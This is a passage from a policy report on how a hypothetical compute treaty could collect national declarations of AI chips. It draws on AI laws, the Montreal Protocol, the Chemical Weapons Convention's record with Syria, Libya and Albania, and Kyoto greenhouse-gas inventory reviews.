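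The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in the stricter class. The company can argue that it doesn't, but the burden of proof is on the company, and the extra duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the stricter class on other grounds. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that do not comply up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

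Of the rules described here, President Biden's 2023 order came closest to a declaration of chips. According to its text in the Federal Register (2023), anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order defined a large cluster as machines in a single data centre, with fast connections between them and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. It also lowered the reporting threshold for models from 10^26 operations to 10^23 if they trained mainly on biological sequences.

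The proposed rule of September 2024 would have made this routine. Companies would have reported every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months, and would have had 30 days to answer follow-up questions from the Bureau of Industry and Security. Under a rule like this, the government of State X in the earlier example would have known about the January crossing before it happened.

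Comments on the proposal closed in October 2024. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the order behind it in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The duty to report clusters had existed for less than fifteen months. A treaty would bind the United States until it withdrew, but if the figures came from a rule like this one, a new president could end the reporting on his first day. The treaty would therefore have to require members to keep a reporting law in force.

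Some American states now have their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before they release a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. A developer has to calculate its total compute to find out whether the law applies, but it doesn't have to report that total to the state.

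| Rule | What triggers it | Compute figure the government receives |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model above 10^25 FLOP | Estimate in FLOP, within 30% |
| US order of 2023, models (revoked) | Model above 10^26 operations | None listed in the order |
| US order of 2023, clusters (revoked) | Data centre with 10^20 operations per second | Location and total computing power |
| California's 2025 act | Model above 10^26 operations | None |

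The same model can also have different totals under different laws. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data. Under the EU's counting rule, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. Orrick's summary of California's definition does not mention synthetic data. If the definition leaves it out, the total there is 9 × 10^25 and the state's law does not apply. Two governments that copied their declarations from company files could therefore report different totals for the same model.

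### Why these laws don't produce a count of chips

A cluster needed about 101,000 H100s to reach the US order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, if speed is measured in 16-bit format. That is slightly more than the invented treaty's threshold for a whole country. If State A copied the order word for word, it would receive no reports, because its largest data centre has 35,000 H100-equivalents. Under the same rule, a state with 300,000 H100s split evenly among five data centres would also receive none.

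Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, pointed out that the order did not specify the number format. In 8-bit format, about 50,000 H100s are enough to trigger the requirement, so all five data centres would have to report. The state could therefore learn of no chips or of 300,000, depending on the format.

EU notices have a different limitation, because they depend on where a model is marketed rather than where it is trained. The Commission can receive a notice about a model that an American company trained in State C, but no notice about a run inside the EU if the developer never intends to sell the model. A company that estimates its compute from hardware might mention that it used 20,000 chips, then use the same chips for its next model and mention them again, so adding up the notices would not show how many chips there are in Europe.

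Before the first declaration, the parties would also have to decide whether the EU declares compute for all 27 members together, since this could change their duties. Under the Montreal Protocol, the EU reports its members' consumption as a single figure, and the members report only their own production. If it did the same for compute, three members with 40,000 H100-equivalents each would together have 120,000 and be in the upper tier, although none would be there alone.

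Companies would probably object to their reports leaving the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the information "extremely sensitive" and promised to treat it as confidential under the Defense Production Act. A national total hides each company's figures only if several companies contribute to it. In a country with one large data centre, the total would reveal that company's figures, so domestic law would have to allow the government to share it, and the treaty body would need rules for protecting it.

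To produce a national count, a law could keep most of the procedures in the 2024 proposal, including the quarterly reports and follow-up questions, but it would need a much lower threshold. A threshold of 10^17 operations per second would cover a site with about 100 H100s, which is about the size that Scher and colleagues think authorities could still find. The law would also have to require reports of chip types and quantities, because a total speed in an unspecified number format cannot be converted reliably, and it would have to cover public bodies as well as companies.

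### Who hosts the chips

Most states would have little to declare. In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins examined where the largest cloud companies offer AI chips to customers and sorted countries into three groups. "Compute North" countries host chips suited to training models, "Compute South" countries host chips better suited to running them, and "Compute Desert" countries host no public cloud AI compute. The study covers only public cloud services, so a country in the desert group could still have a private or military cluster.

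Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that a government can probably enforce its own AI rules more easily if the hardware is in its territory. This is less certain for middle-income countries whose data centres belong to foreign companies, and these countries would be the hardest cases for a treaty that counts chips by location.

Suppose a State B cloud company runs a campus with 60,000 H100-equivalents in State M and plans to add 50,000. State M has an investment agency that brought the company in, a customs service that recorded the equipment as "servers", and three officials who work on technology policy. The company rents the campus to foreign labs and regards its contents as a trade secret. When the extension opens, State M will have 110,000 H100-equivalents and move to the upper tier. It will have to admit inspectors to a site it doesn't run and give notice of training runs it will learn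 of only if the tenant tells the company and the company tells the government.

State M's government could also know less about the campus than State B's. The 2023 US order, as worded, did not limit its reporting requirement to clusters in the United States, so an American company with a large enough cluster abroad would apparently have had to report it to the US government. If State B had a similar rule, it would have a figure for the campus and could choose whether to share it with State M.

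State M's job is easier than State A's in one respect, though. It has one site and one owner, so it can make a quarterly list of chips a condition of the building permit or the electricity contract. But it lacks staff who can tell whether the list is plausible, and the confidence to insist when the company hints that it could build the extension in a neighbouring country. A country's average income doesn't reflect either problem, so a treaty that helped only its poorest members would miss State M.

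### What the ozone treaty's record suggests

The Montreal Protocol is a useful test of whether poorer states can file yearly figures at all, because nearly every country belongs to it. Members must report their production, imports and exports of controlled substances by 30 September of the following year, and the parties encourage reporting by 30 June. The figures below come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026), which covers reports received by late August 2026.

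| Data for | Parties | Reported by 30 June | Reported by 30 September | Reported so far | Used the online system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 197 | 130 | 180 | 197 | 4 |
| 2017 | 197 | 133 | 190 | 197 | 7 |
| 2019 | 198 | 109 | 176 | 198 | 105 |
| 2021 | 198 | 118 | 176 | 198 | 112 |
| 2023 | 198 | 81 | 163 | 198 | 115 |
| 2024 | 198 | 74 | 170 | 197 | 128 |

Almost all parties report eventually. For 2024, only Armenia's figures were still missing, and none are missing for 1986 to 2023. However, the number of parties reporting by the deadline fell from 190 for 2017 to 163 for 2023, while most of them moved to online forms. The forms may not have caused the drop, since many countries took on new reporting duties for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) in the same period, but an online system clearly does not guarantee that reports arrive on time.

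Developing countries report under the Montreal Protocol about as promptly as developed ones. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2025), 16 parties had still not reported for 2024 on 21 October 2025, three weeks after the deadline. Three of them, Austria, Iceland and Romania, are among the 51 parties that the protocol treats as developed, and the other 13 are among the 147 developing ones. By that date, 94% of developed parties and 91% of developing ones had reported. For 2025 data, 70% of developing countries had reported by late August, compared with 65% of developed ones.

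This is encouraging for a compute treaty, but the protocol has a fund that pays for national ozone offices in developing countries. The 91% therefore shows only what poorer states do when somebody pays for the staff. The reports they file can also be wrong. Mozambique, for example, later cut its HFC figure for 2024 by almost half.

Publicity seems to prompt late parties to report. The Secretariat listed the 16 missing parties in a document for the annual meeting in early November 2025, together with a draft decision. By the time the parties adopted the decision, only four were left on the list, and three of those have reported since. Even a few weeks' delay matters for a treaty with automatic reclassification, because a state near the threshold that reports late keeps its old tier in the meantime, unless the treaty has a rule for missing figures.

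A first declaration may be harder than the yearly ones that follow. Countries that join the Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, must report figures for three past years as a baseline. In late August 2026, five recent members had missed their deadlines: Azerbaijan, the Central African Republic, Mauritania, Nepal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Each has to reconstruct imports from years when it may have had no reason to record them. Members of a compute treaty would face the same problem if they had to declare chips already in the country, because customs officers who recorded "servers" in 2024 did not write down which chips were inside.

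### Making a declaration cheaper

The easiest remedy is the nil declaration, in which a state affirms that it has nothing to report. Under the 2024 US proposal, a company with no relevant activities would have needed only to confirm this each quarter. In a treaty, nil declarations would distinguish states with nothing to report from states that had failed to report. The Ozone Secretariat had to resolve a similar ambiguity for 2024, when eight parties sent in forms with blank cells. All eight later confirmed that the blanks meant zero or sent different forms. A state is also responsible for a zero it has declared. If a large data centre turns up in a state that filed no report, the state can say it was late, but if it declared zero, it made a false statement.

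A nil declaration is useful only if someone has checked. It would be better to ask a small ministry whether the country has any site above a certain size than whether it has any advanced chips at all. Officials can find out about large sites from the electricity company, but they would have to guess whether there is a single advanced chip in the country. At the H100's rated power of 700 watts, 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts for the chips alone, and the grid operator in a small country knows which customers use that much. A site with 100 chips would be much harder to find this way, so the nil declaration would be reliable only for large sites.

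Simplified forms could help states that have some chips but are far from the threshold. The Paris Agreement lets developing countries decide for themselves where they need flexibility in their climate reports, which international experts then review. This flexibility works less well when the report determines the state's own category, because a state near the threshold could choose whatever simplification kept its total down. The treaty could avoid this by requiring every simplification to round up. If a state knows it has 6,000 advanced chips but not which kind, it could count each one at the highest value in the treaty's table. If that value is 2.5, the state declares 15,000 H100-equivalents, which is too high but does no harm.

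If State M knew only that its campus held 45,000 chips, the same rule would require it to declare a total of 112,500 and move up a tier, although the true total might be 60,000. The company would then have a good reason to supply the actual chip types, since it presumably doesn't want inspectors either. But if it refused, State M would remain in the higher tier through no fault of its own. States in this position need the right to ask the treaty body to get the list from the company's home government.

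Exporting countries could also supply some of the figures. Under the Montreal Protocol, they named the destination for 99% of the quantities they shipped in 2024, by weight, while importing countries named the source for only 72%. In May 2026 the Ozone Secretariat sent summaries of the exporters' figures to the 161 destination countries. A compute treaty could give every state a similar list of the chips that others had shipped to it, as a starting point for its own declaration. This should work better for chips than for chemicals, because so few companies make advanced chips. The list would still miss smuggled chips and chips that buyers had resold.

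Direct reporting by cloud companies would bypass host governments, the weakest part of the reporting process. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so five lists sorted by country would cover most of the information a treaty needs. The 2023 order is a partial precedent. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models on their machines, and to stop working with foreign resellers that did not pass on the same information. Those reports would have gone to the US government, though, not to the customer's government or the host's.

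Treaties bind states, so the companies' home governments would have to require these reports by law. This would give the United States in particular a lot of influence over the figures that set other countries' tiers, which some host countries would find unacceptable. The reports also wouldn't help verify a host's declaration, because both would come from the same records. As a reasonable compromise, the company could send one list to the host government and the treaty body at the same time, and the host could sign the declaration after having a chance to object.

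The most expensive remedy is to pay for national offices, as the ozone fund does. This would be wasteful for a country in the compute desert, since a full-time office would have only one form a year to fill in, and a shared regional desk could do that. State M has a stronger case for its own office, which would need perhaps two engineers and a lawyer. It could fund the office by charging the campus a registration fee, which would be trivial next to the cost of the hardware, but the office would then depend on the company whose chips it counts. An international fund avoids that dependence.

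Legal help should come first. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, helps its members with the national laws they need to carry out the treaty. A compute treaty could offer a model statute that sets the reporting threshold, covers foreign-owned sites and public bodies, and lets the government pass figures abroad. State M would need this statute before the company's extension opened, because it has much more bargaining power before it grants a permit than after the campus is running. If companies had to report their plans six months ahead, as the US proposal required, the treaty body could see which states were about to reach the threshold and send its lawyers and engineers there first.

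## Declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has relied on national declarations since 1997. Its 193 members collect figures from their companies, much as a compute treaty would require them to do for chips. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) reviews the declarations and sends inspectors.

The Convention gives every member the same duty to destroy its chemical weapons and make no more, so it has no tiers of members. Its quantity thresholds apply to individual plants. When the quantity a government declares for a plant passes a threshold, the plant becomes open to inspection without any vote. The thresholds are therefore a small-scale precedent for automatic reclassification.

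### The first thirty days

A new member has 30 days to make two declarations. Under Article III, it states whether it has chemical weapons and, if so, how many and where they are. It also lists the factories that have made such weapons since 1 January 1946 and outlines how it will destroy them. Under Article VI, it declares civilian plants that make or use chemicals that could be used in weapons. These plants are legal, and most have nothing to do with weapons.

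The Convention's 30-day deadline for first declarations is a quarter of the time Scher and colleagues allow for the first register of chips. Not every state has met it. In May 2021, 24 years after the Convention took effect, Tonga still had not submitted its first industrial declaration, according to OPCW (2021). Nobody seriously suspected Tonga of hiding a chemical industry, so the delay did little harm. A compute treaty could allow the same delay for a state that has no large data centres.

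The Convention also allows for late discoveries of old weapons, such as shells from the First World War. A state that finds some on its territory has 180 days to declare them, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act annual report 2025*. This rule is useful because it lets a government correct an honest omission without admitting to a breach.

### Thresholds by class of chemical

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons agents with almost no other use. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. A fourth class covers plants that make other organic chemicals, because such plants could often switch to making more dangerous ones. The treaty's Verification Annex sets the yearly quantities that trigger a declaration.

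| Class | Example | Declare the plant above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 grams, for research or medicine | Every declared plant |
| Schedule 2 | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kilogram | 10 kilograms |
| Schedule 2 | Amiton, once a pesticide | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
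| Other organic chemicals | Many | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The gap between the last two columns gives the OPCW some warning. A plant that processes 8 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year is already on record before it reaches 10 tonnes and becomes liable to inspection. A compute treaty could do the same by setting a registration limit well below the tier threshold.

The Schedule 2 test covers the previous three years as well as the coming one, so a plant that processed 12 tonnes two years ago and 6 tonnes last year remains open to inspection. Under the hypothetical compute treaty, by contrast, a state could ship chips abroad in December, declare a low figure for 31 December and bring them back in January. A three-year test would make that much less attractive.

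Members report past activities within 90 days of the end of the year. They report the next year's planned activities by early October for Schedule 1 and early November for Schedules 2 and 3. With a November forecast, the treaty body would have known about State X's January crossing in advance. Schedule 2 plants must also announce any extra activity at least five days before it starts.

Companies often sell these chemicals in mixtures, which made counting harder than it looks from the table. The Convention exempts low concentrations without defining "low". In 2000, members agreed on a limit of 30% for Schedule 3 and most of Schedule 2, but they did not settle the rule for the most toxic Schedule 2 chemicals until 2009. Until members agreed on these rules, two governments could count the same drum differently. They could also count the same AI chip differently, because its measured performance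 depends on the number format, so it would be better to specify the format before the first declaration.

### Who files on time

According to OPCW (2026), 66 members with activities to declare for 2025 met the deadline of 31 March 2026, and six more filed nil declarations. The number has hardly changed in recent years, as it was also 66 for 2020 and, according to OPCW (2023), 68 for 2022.

The measured share of members that file on time depends on the date of the count. By the end of May 2025, 83 members had declared activities for 2024, and OPCW (2025) found that 69 of them (83%) had submitted at least part of the declaration on time. For 2023, OPCW (2025) counted at the end of December 2024, nine months after the deadline. By then 88 members had filed, 68 of them (77%) on time. The share for 2023 may be lower only because more late declarations had arrived.

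Members with no relevant industry don't have to file a nil declaration, although some do. For 2023, the other 105 members sent either a nil declaration or nothing. A missing declaration could mean that a member had no relevant industry or that it failed to declare, and compulsory nil declarations would remove this ambiguity.

### Two accounts of one shipment

The exporting and importing states both report transfers of scheduled chemicals. For Schedule 1 chemicals, both must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before each transfer, so its staff can match individual shipments. For Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, they report yearly totals for each partner country. If State B declares exports of 50 tonnes to State C and State C declares imports of 42 tonnes from State B, the OPCW can ask both to explain the difference.

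Two countries' declarations of the same trade can differ for many innocent reasons. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, or one company may report the weight of a solution and the other the weight of the chemical in it. Countries may also apply different minimum quantities. Britain applies none to its national totals for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). If the importing country ignored anything under a tonne, Britain would declare a sale of 800 kilograms and the importing country would not. A mismatch also doesn't show which country's declaration is wrong.

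The comparison covers only trade, so a chemical that a country makes and uses at home never appears in another country's figures. This is a serious limitation because many countries have chemical plants. Chips would be easier to check, since most states import all their advanced chips and serial numbers would let the treaty body match them individually, as with Schedule 1. The exceptions are states that make chips, such as China, whose growing domestic supply no exporter can confirm.

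### Inspecting what members declare

In routine inspections, inspectors check whether a declared plant does what its government reported. They compare the declaration with production records, walk through the plant and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They give at least 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours for plants that produce Schedule 3 or other organic chemicals. An inspection lasts at most 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and 24 hours at the others.

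The number of inspections also depends partly on the state's own declaration. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals combined, a state need accept no more than three inspections a year plus 5% of the number of plant sites it has declared, up to a limit of 20. A state that declares 100 sites can receive up to eight inspections a year. If it leaves out 40 of them, the maximum falls to six and the omitted sites avoid routine inspection.

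The OPCW planned 241 industrial inspections a year before the pandemic and 200 a year for 2024 and 2025. With several thousand declared sites, many plants can go years without a visit. The OPCW chooses sites partly at random, and the chance of an inspection is enough to make declaring false figures risky for a company that would also have to falsify its production records.

The OPCW is also short of cash because members, above all the United States, have paid late, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. In early October 2026 the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, warned diplomats that it might have to cut core activities. A compute treaty that relied on inspectors would have the same weakness, and its largest contributor would probably also be the state with the most chips to inspect.

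### The challenge inspection that nobody requests

The Convention covers undeclared sites through challenge inspections. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours of receiving the request. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. It must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of arrival and let it in within 108 hours.

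In principle, challenge inspections close the gap that routine inspection leaves, but no member requested one in the Convention's first 25 years. A government that requests one must name a place, which may expose its intelligence sources, and it is embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. It may also expect a request in return. Members have other ways to check compliance. The United States, for example, reviews other members' compliance itself, using intelligence among other information (U.S. State Department, 2024).

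The 108 hours the Convention allows before inspectors enter a site would be too long for chips. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, eight to a server, contains 1,250 servers, and a crew could empty it in that time by removing about 12 an hour. The Convention reduces this risk by letting inspectors watch the exits once they reach the site, but the state still has up to 36 hours before then.

### Syria's declaration

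Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States had threatened air strikes, and Russia helped broker Syria's accession as an alternative. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The declared chemicals left the country in 2014, and other states have destroyed them all. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a monthly report dated 24 May, reports that inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities on Syria's list.

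In 2014 the OPCW created a Declaration Assessment Team to work with Syrian officials on gaps in Syria's declaration. By September 2021 Syria had amended the declaration 17 times and 20 issues remained open, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). By October 2024 it had made 20 amendments. The team raised 26 issues in all and resolved seven, so 19 were still open when President Bashar al-Assad fell that December, one fewer than in September 2021.

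The OPCW's then director-general said in a December 2024 speech that Syria might have left significant amounts of chemical weapons out of its declaration, and that it had declared others whose fate nobody could verify (OPCW (2024)). The second problem arises when a state says it used up or destroyed material before inspectors arrived. A compute treaty would face the same problem whenever a government claimed to have scrapped its older chips before joining.

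Inspectors had better access in Syria than the Convention normally gives them, because a special decision of September 2013 let them visit any site that another member linked to the weapons programme, without a challenge inspection. But they still depended on Syria to answer their questions. In July 2021, Syria told the OPCW that Israeli missiles had hit a former production site involved in one of the open issues. The OPCW wrote three times for details and, according to Al-Bab, received no reply. Syria also claimed that the strikes had destroyed two gas cylinders that were evidence in an investigation of a chemical attack.

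The clearest proof of an incomplete declaration was Syrian forces' use of sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, three years after the declared stock had left the country. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare all its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the convention's members suspended several of its rights, including its vote.

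That penalty came seven and a half years after the declaration and still didn't produce a correct one. The OPCW could establish that Syria's total was too low, but not by how much. This is a serious problem for any treaty with automatic tiers, because a finding that a declaration is wrong cannot change a state's tier unless someone also supplies another figure to compare with the threshold.

### What came out after Assad fell

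Progress came after Syria's government changed. Besides the 26 declared locations, the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved in chemical weapons activities. Its teams began to visit them in March 2025 with the new government's help, and a new Office of Special Missions took over the 19 open issues that June. By May 2026 the teams had visited more than 20 locations and thought at least four might have required a declaration.

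Former weapons experts were especially valuable. In August 2025 they told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo. Security conditions delayed the visit until late January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. According to the February OPCW report, Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed by a local scrapyard. More than a dozen large storage containers at the site were empty. The government opened an investigation, but the episode shows that a good tip is of little use without quick access, even when the authorities are cooperating.

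In May 2026 inspectors at several undeclared sites in Syria found dozens of bombs and rockets, chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Fadel Abdulghany of the Syrian Network for Human Rights puts the number at more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs. His *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* calls Syria's 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. The rockets included the type used in the Ghouta attack, which led to the declaration.

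Syria's new government corrected the declaration in June, adding a production facility, two storage sites and munitions. Syria regained its rights on 9 July, and in August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. The search was still under way in November, when inspectors identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to the state news agency SANA's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*.

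Syria may never produce a complete declaration. Its ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Arms Control Today that he didn't expect a 100% accurate one, partly because Israeli air strikes had complicated the search (Flatoff 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). A government that wants to declare everything can still fail if its predecessor hid the records and bombs have destroyed the sites.

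### Libya and Albania

Libya's omissions also came to light only because the government that made the declaration lost power. Muammar Gaddafi's government joined the Convention in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas, along with the ingredients for more. After rebels overthrew him in 2011, the new authorities declared mustard gas and artillery shells that he had left out, and inspectors confirmed this in January 2012.

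Albania's failure to declare its stock involved no evident deceit. It had been a member since the convention took effect in 1997 but had apparently lost track of chemical weapons that its communist government had acquired decades earlier. In late 2002 a government search found about 16 tonnes of agent, mostly mustard gas, in mountain bunkers, and Albania declared it the next year. In 2007 Albania became the first member to finish destroying its declared chemical weapons. Routine inspections could not have found the stock, because there was no declared site to inspect. Neither the Albanian case nor the Libyan one involved a challenge inspection.

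### How far chips resemble chemicals

A tiered compute treaty would in one respect need less precise declarations than the Convention does. The Convention bans chemical weapons altogether, so a single hidden bomb is a breach. Under a tiered treaty, an incomplete declaration would still put a state in the right tier unless the omissions were large enough to move it across a threshold. If a hypothetical treaty had put states with more than 1,000 tonnes of chemical agents in its upper tier, Syria's declared 1,300 tonnes would have placed it there despite its omissions. Albania's declaration of nothing would still have placed it correctly in the lower tier.

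Hidden chips also lose their value faster than hidden chemicals. Albania's mustard gas was still dangerous after about 30 years, whereas a chip of that age would be useless for training a modern model. However, compute thresholds would need regular revision, while the Convention's thresholds can stay the same because a kilogram of sarin is as deadly now as it was in 1993.

Chemicals leave better evidence than training runs do. Inspectors in Syria found a warfare agent in samples from decayed barrels in the ground, and a second one in later samples. An empty server hall holds no comparable residue, though its electricity bills may survive. Chemical attacks also revealed Syria's hidden stock. The nearest equivalent in AI is the release of a model too powerful to have been trained on the compute its country declared. If a military secretly trained a model for its own use, outsiders would have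 no such clue and would have to rely on people from inside the programme, as the OPCW did near Aleppo.

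## Greenhouse-gas inventories and their expert review

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 addition to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), reviewers of greenhouse-gas reports could replace a state's figure with their own, a power the OPCW lacked in Syria. If they found serious enough problems in a state's report, the state could also lose its right to trade emission allowances.

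The protocol limited the emissions of developed countries from 2008 to 2012. UNFCCC's *Greenhouse gas inventories and additional information submitted by Parties* contains the formula:

five-year limit = emissions in the base year (usually 1990) × agreed percentage × 5

A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had agreed to limit its emissions to 92% of that level could emit 460 million tonnes over the five years. Greece's limit was 125% of its base-year emissions, according to a UNFCCC review of its climate report. All the figures except the percentage came from the state's own reports. A government could therefore gain by overstating its base-year emissions or understating its later ones, and the review rules had to guard against both.

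### How a country estimates its emissions

A greenhouse-gas inventory is an estimate of a country's emissions, which nobody meters as a whole. Officials multiply the amount of each activity by an emission factor, the amount of gas that one unit of the activity releases, and add up the results. If power stations burn 10 million tonnes of coal and each tonne releases 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the inventory shows 24 million tonnes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on the subject, publishes the list of sources, the methods and the default factors. An inventory is therefore more like an estimate of a training run's compute, which relies on an assumed utilisation rate, than like a list of chips.

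The protocol also required each developed member to have a "national system", meaning the laws, institutions and procedures behind its inventory (UNFCCC, *Report of the Conference of the Parties*, 2006). The government had to name a single body with overall responsibility, make sure its staff were competent, estimate the uncertainty of every source and keep an archive that reviewers could inspect. Reviewers could find fault with this system even if they had not found a wrong number, as they did with Greece.

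### One inventory, from submission to final report

The inventory for 2010 was due on 15 April 2012, so officials had about 15 months after the end of the year to prepare it. The table shows how late each step could come if everyone used all the time the rules allowed.

| Weeks after the due date | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The state submits its inventory |
| 4 | Reviewers send the state a draft report on the initial check |
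| 6 | The state sends corrections |
| 10 | Reviewers finish the initial check |
| 25 | Reviewers send the state a list of problems |
| 31 | The state replies and may revise its estimates |
| 39 | Reviewers send a draft report, with any adjustments |
| 43 | The state comments on the draft |
| 47 | Reviewers finish the final report |

A state whose language is not an official UN language could have up to four more weeks to comment. This brought the total to 51 weeks, within the one-year limit that the rules set for the whole review. A state that submitted its inventory late had less time to comment on the initial check, but it did not lose time if the reviewers' draft was late.

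The initial check, which was largely automated, looked for missing tables, gases and sources. The UNFCCC secretariat then carried out the "synthesis and assessment", a set of standard comparisons that flagged unusual figures for the experts.

Pulles (2016), who had served on expert review teams, describes how they worked in *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?* A team usually had a generalist and specialists in energy, industry, agriculture, land use and waste. For an in-country review, six experts visited one state. For a centralised review, about twelve met in Bonn for six days and reviewed the inventories of three to five states. Reviewers had to visit each state at least once between 2008 and 2012, at a time the state agreed to.

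Governments nominated the experts, who served in a personal capacity. No expert could review their own country, or a country that had nominated or paid for them. One of the two lead reviewers came from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The same team could not review a country two years in a row.

The experts checked the inventory against the IPCC's methods, the state's earlier inventories and, where feasible, outside statistics, but not against independent atmospheric measurements. Pulles notes that the UNFCCC's definition of accuracy includes the words "as far as can be judged", so an inventory counted as accurate if it followed the agreed methods and had no visible bias.

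If a state did not hand over the data needed to judge an estimate, the expert review team had to assume that the state had not followed the guidelines. A compute treaty should copy this rule, because otherwise a state with a doubtful figure would do best to withhold the data behind it.

The timetable would be harder to copy. Reviewers could finish with the 2010 inventory as late as March 2013, more than 26 months after the year it covered. With the same delay, and at its earlier rate of growth, State X's compute would have risen from 98,000 H100-equivalents to more than 200,000 by the time its first figure was final. The delay mattered less under Kyoto because a country's emissions seldom change by more than a few per cent a year.

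### When reviewers replaced a figure

Reviewers could adjust a figure only if the inventory was incomplete or departed from the IPCC's methods, and only after giving the state a chance to correct it. They had to replace as little as possible, so if a state had counted its coal properly but used the wrong emission factor, they kept the coal figure and changed the factor.

The rules ranked the methods in order of preference. Reviewers first tried the IPCC's simplest default method, using the state's own data if they were sound and otherwise figures from bodies such as the International Energy Agency. If that was impossible, they could extend the state's trend from earlier years. As a last resort, they could apply the average rate of similar countries, for example per person. Under the rules, reviewers were not to spend time looking for new national data.

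They then multiplied the result by a "conservativeness factor":

adjusted figure = reviewers' estimate × conservativeness factor

Suppose a state left its 2010 landfill methane out of its inventory, and the default method estimated it at 2 million tonnes. With an illustrative factor of 1.2, the reviewers would enter 2.4 million tonnes. For the base year, they adjusted estimates downward, because lower base-year emissions meant a lower limit. A factor of 0.8 would reduce the same 2 million tonnes to 1.6 million.

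The bias was deliberate. The reviewers' estimate was rough, and a neutral one would have been too low about half the time, so a state might have done as well by leaving the landfills out as by counting them. With the factor, leaving them out raised the state's total by an average of 0.4 million tonnes compared with counting them. The decision that set up the procedure described adjustments as an incentive to report properly, not a substitute for doing so.

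For the same reason, reviewers did not correct errors that put the state at a disadvantage. If it had overestimated its 2010 emissions, they could advise it to revise the figure, but they did not lower the total themselves. An accepted total could therefore be too high, but a review could not make it too low.

The state had four weeks to accept or reject an adjustment, and silence counted as acceptance. If the state objected, a Compliance Committee decided. The state could also submit a better estimate up until it submitted its 2012 inventory, or with that inventory, and this estimate replaced the reviewers' if they accepted it. An adjustment to the base-year estimate became final once it had been used to set the state's five-year emissions limit.

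This procedure would have given the OPCW a number for Syria, but perhaps not a useful one. Every country has landfills and the IPCC lists them as a source of emissions, so reviewers notice when a country leaves that entry blank, and they have a standard method for filling it. If a country hides a weapons stockpile or a data centre, its declaration has no blank entry to alert reviewers.

### From a finding to a lost right

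Developed countries could meet their limits partly by buying allowances from others, each worth one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in another gas. Under UNFCCC's *Modalities, rules and guidelines for emissions trading*, a state could trade only if it had a calculated limit, a national system and a registry (a set of electronic accounts for allowances), and submitted a sound inventory every year. A companion decision, 15/CMP.1, set numerical criteria for an unsound inventory.

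| Problem | When the state failed the test |
|---|---|
| Late inventory | More than six weeks after the due date |
| Missing source | The source had made up 7% or more of emissions in the latest reviewed inventory that included it |
| Large adjustment | The adjusted total was more than 7% above the state's own in any one year |
| Accumulated adjustments | The yearly percentages added up to more than 20 |
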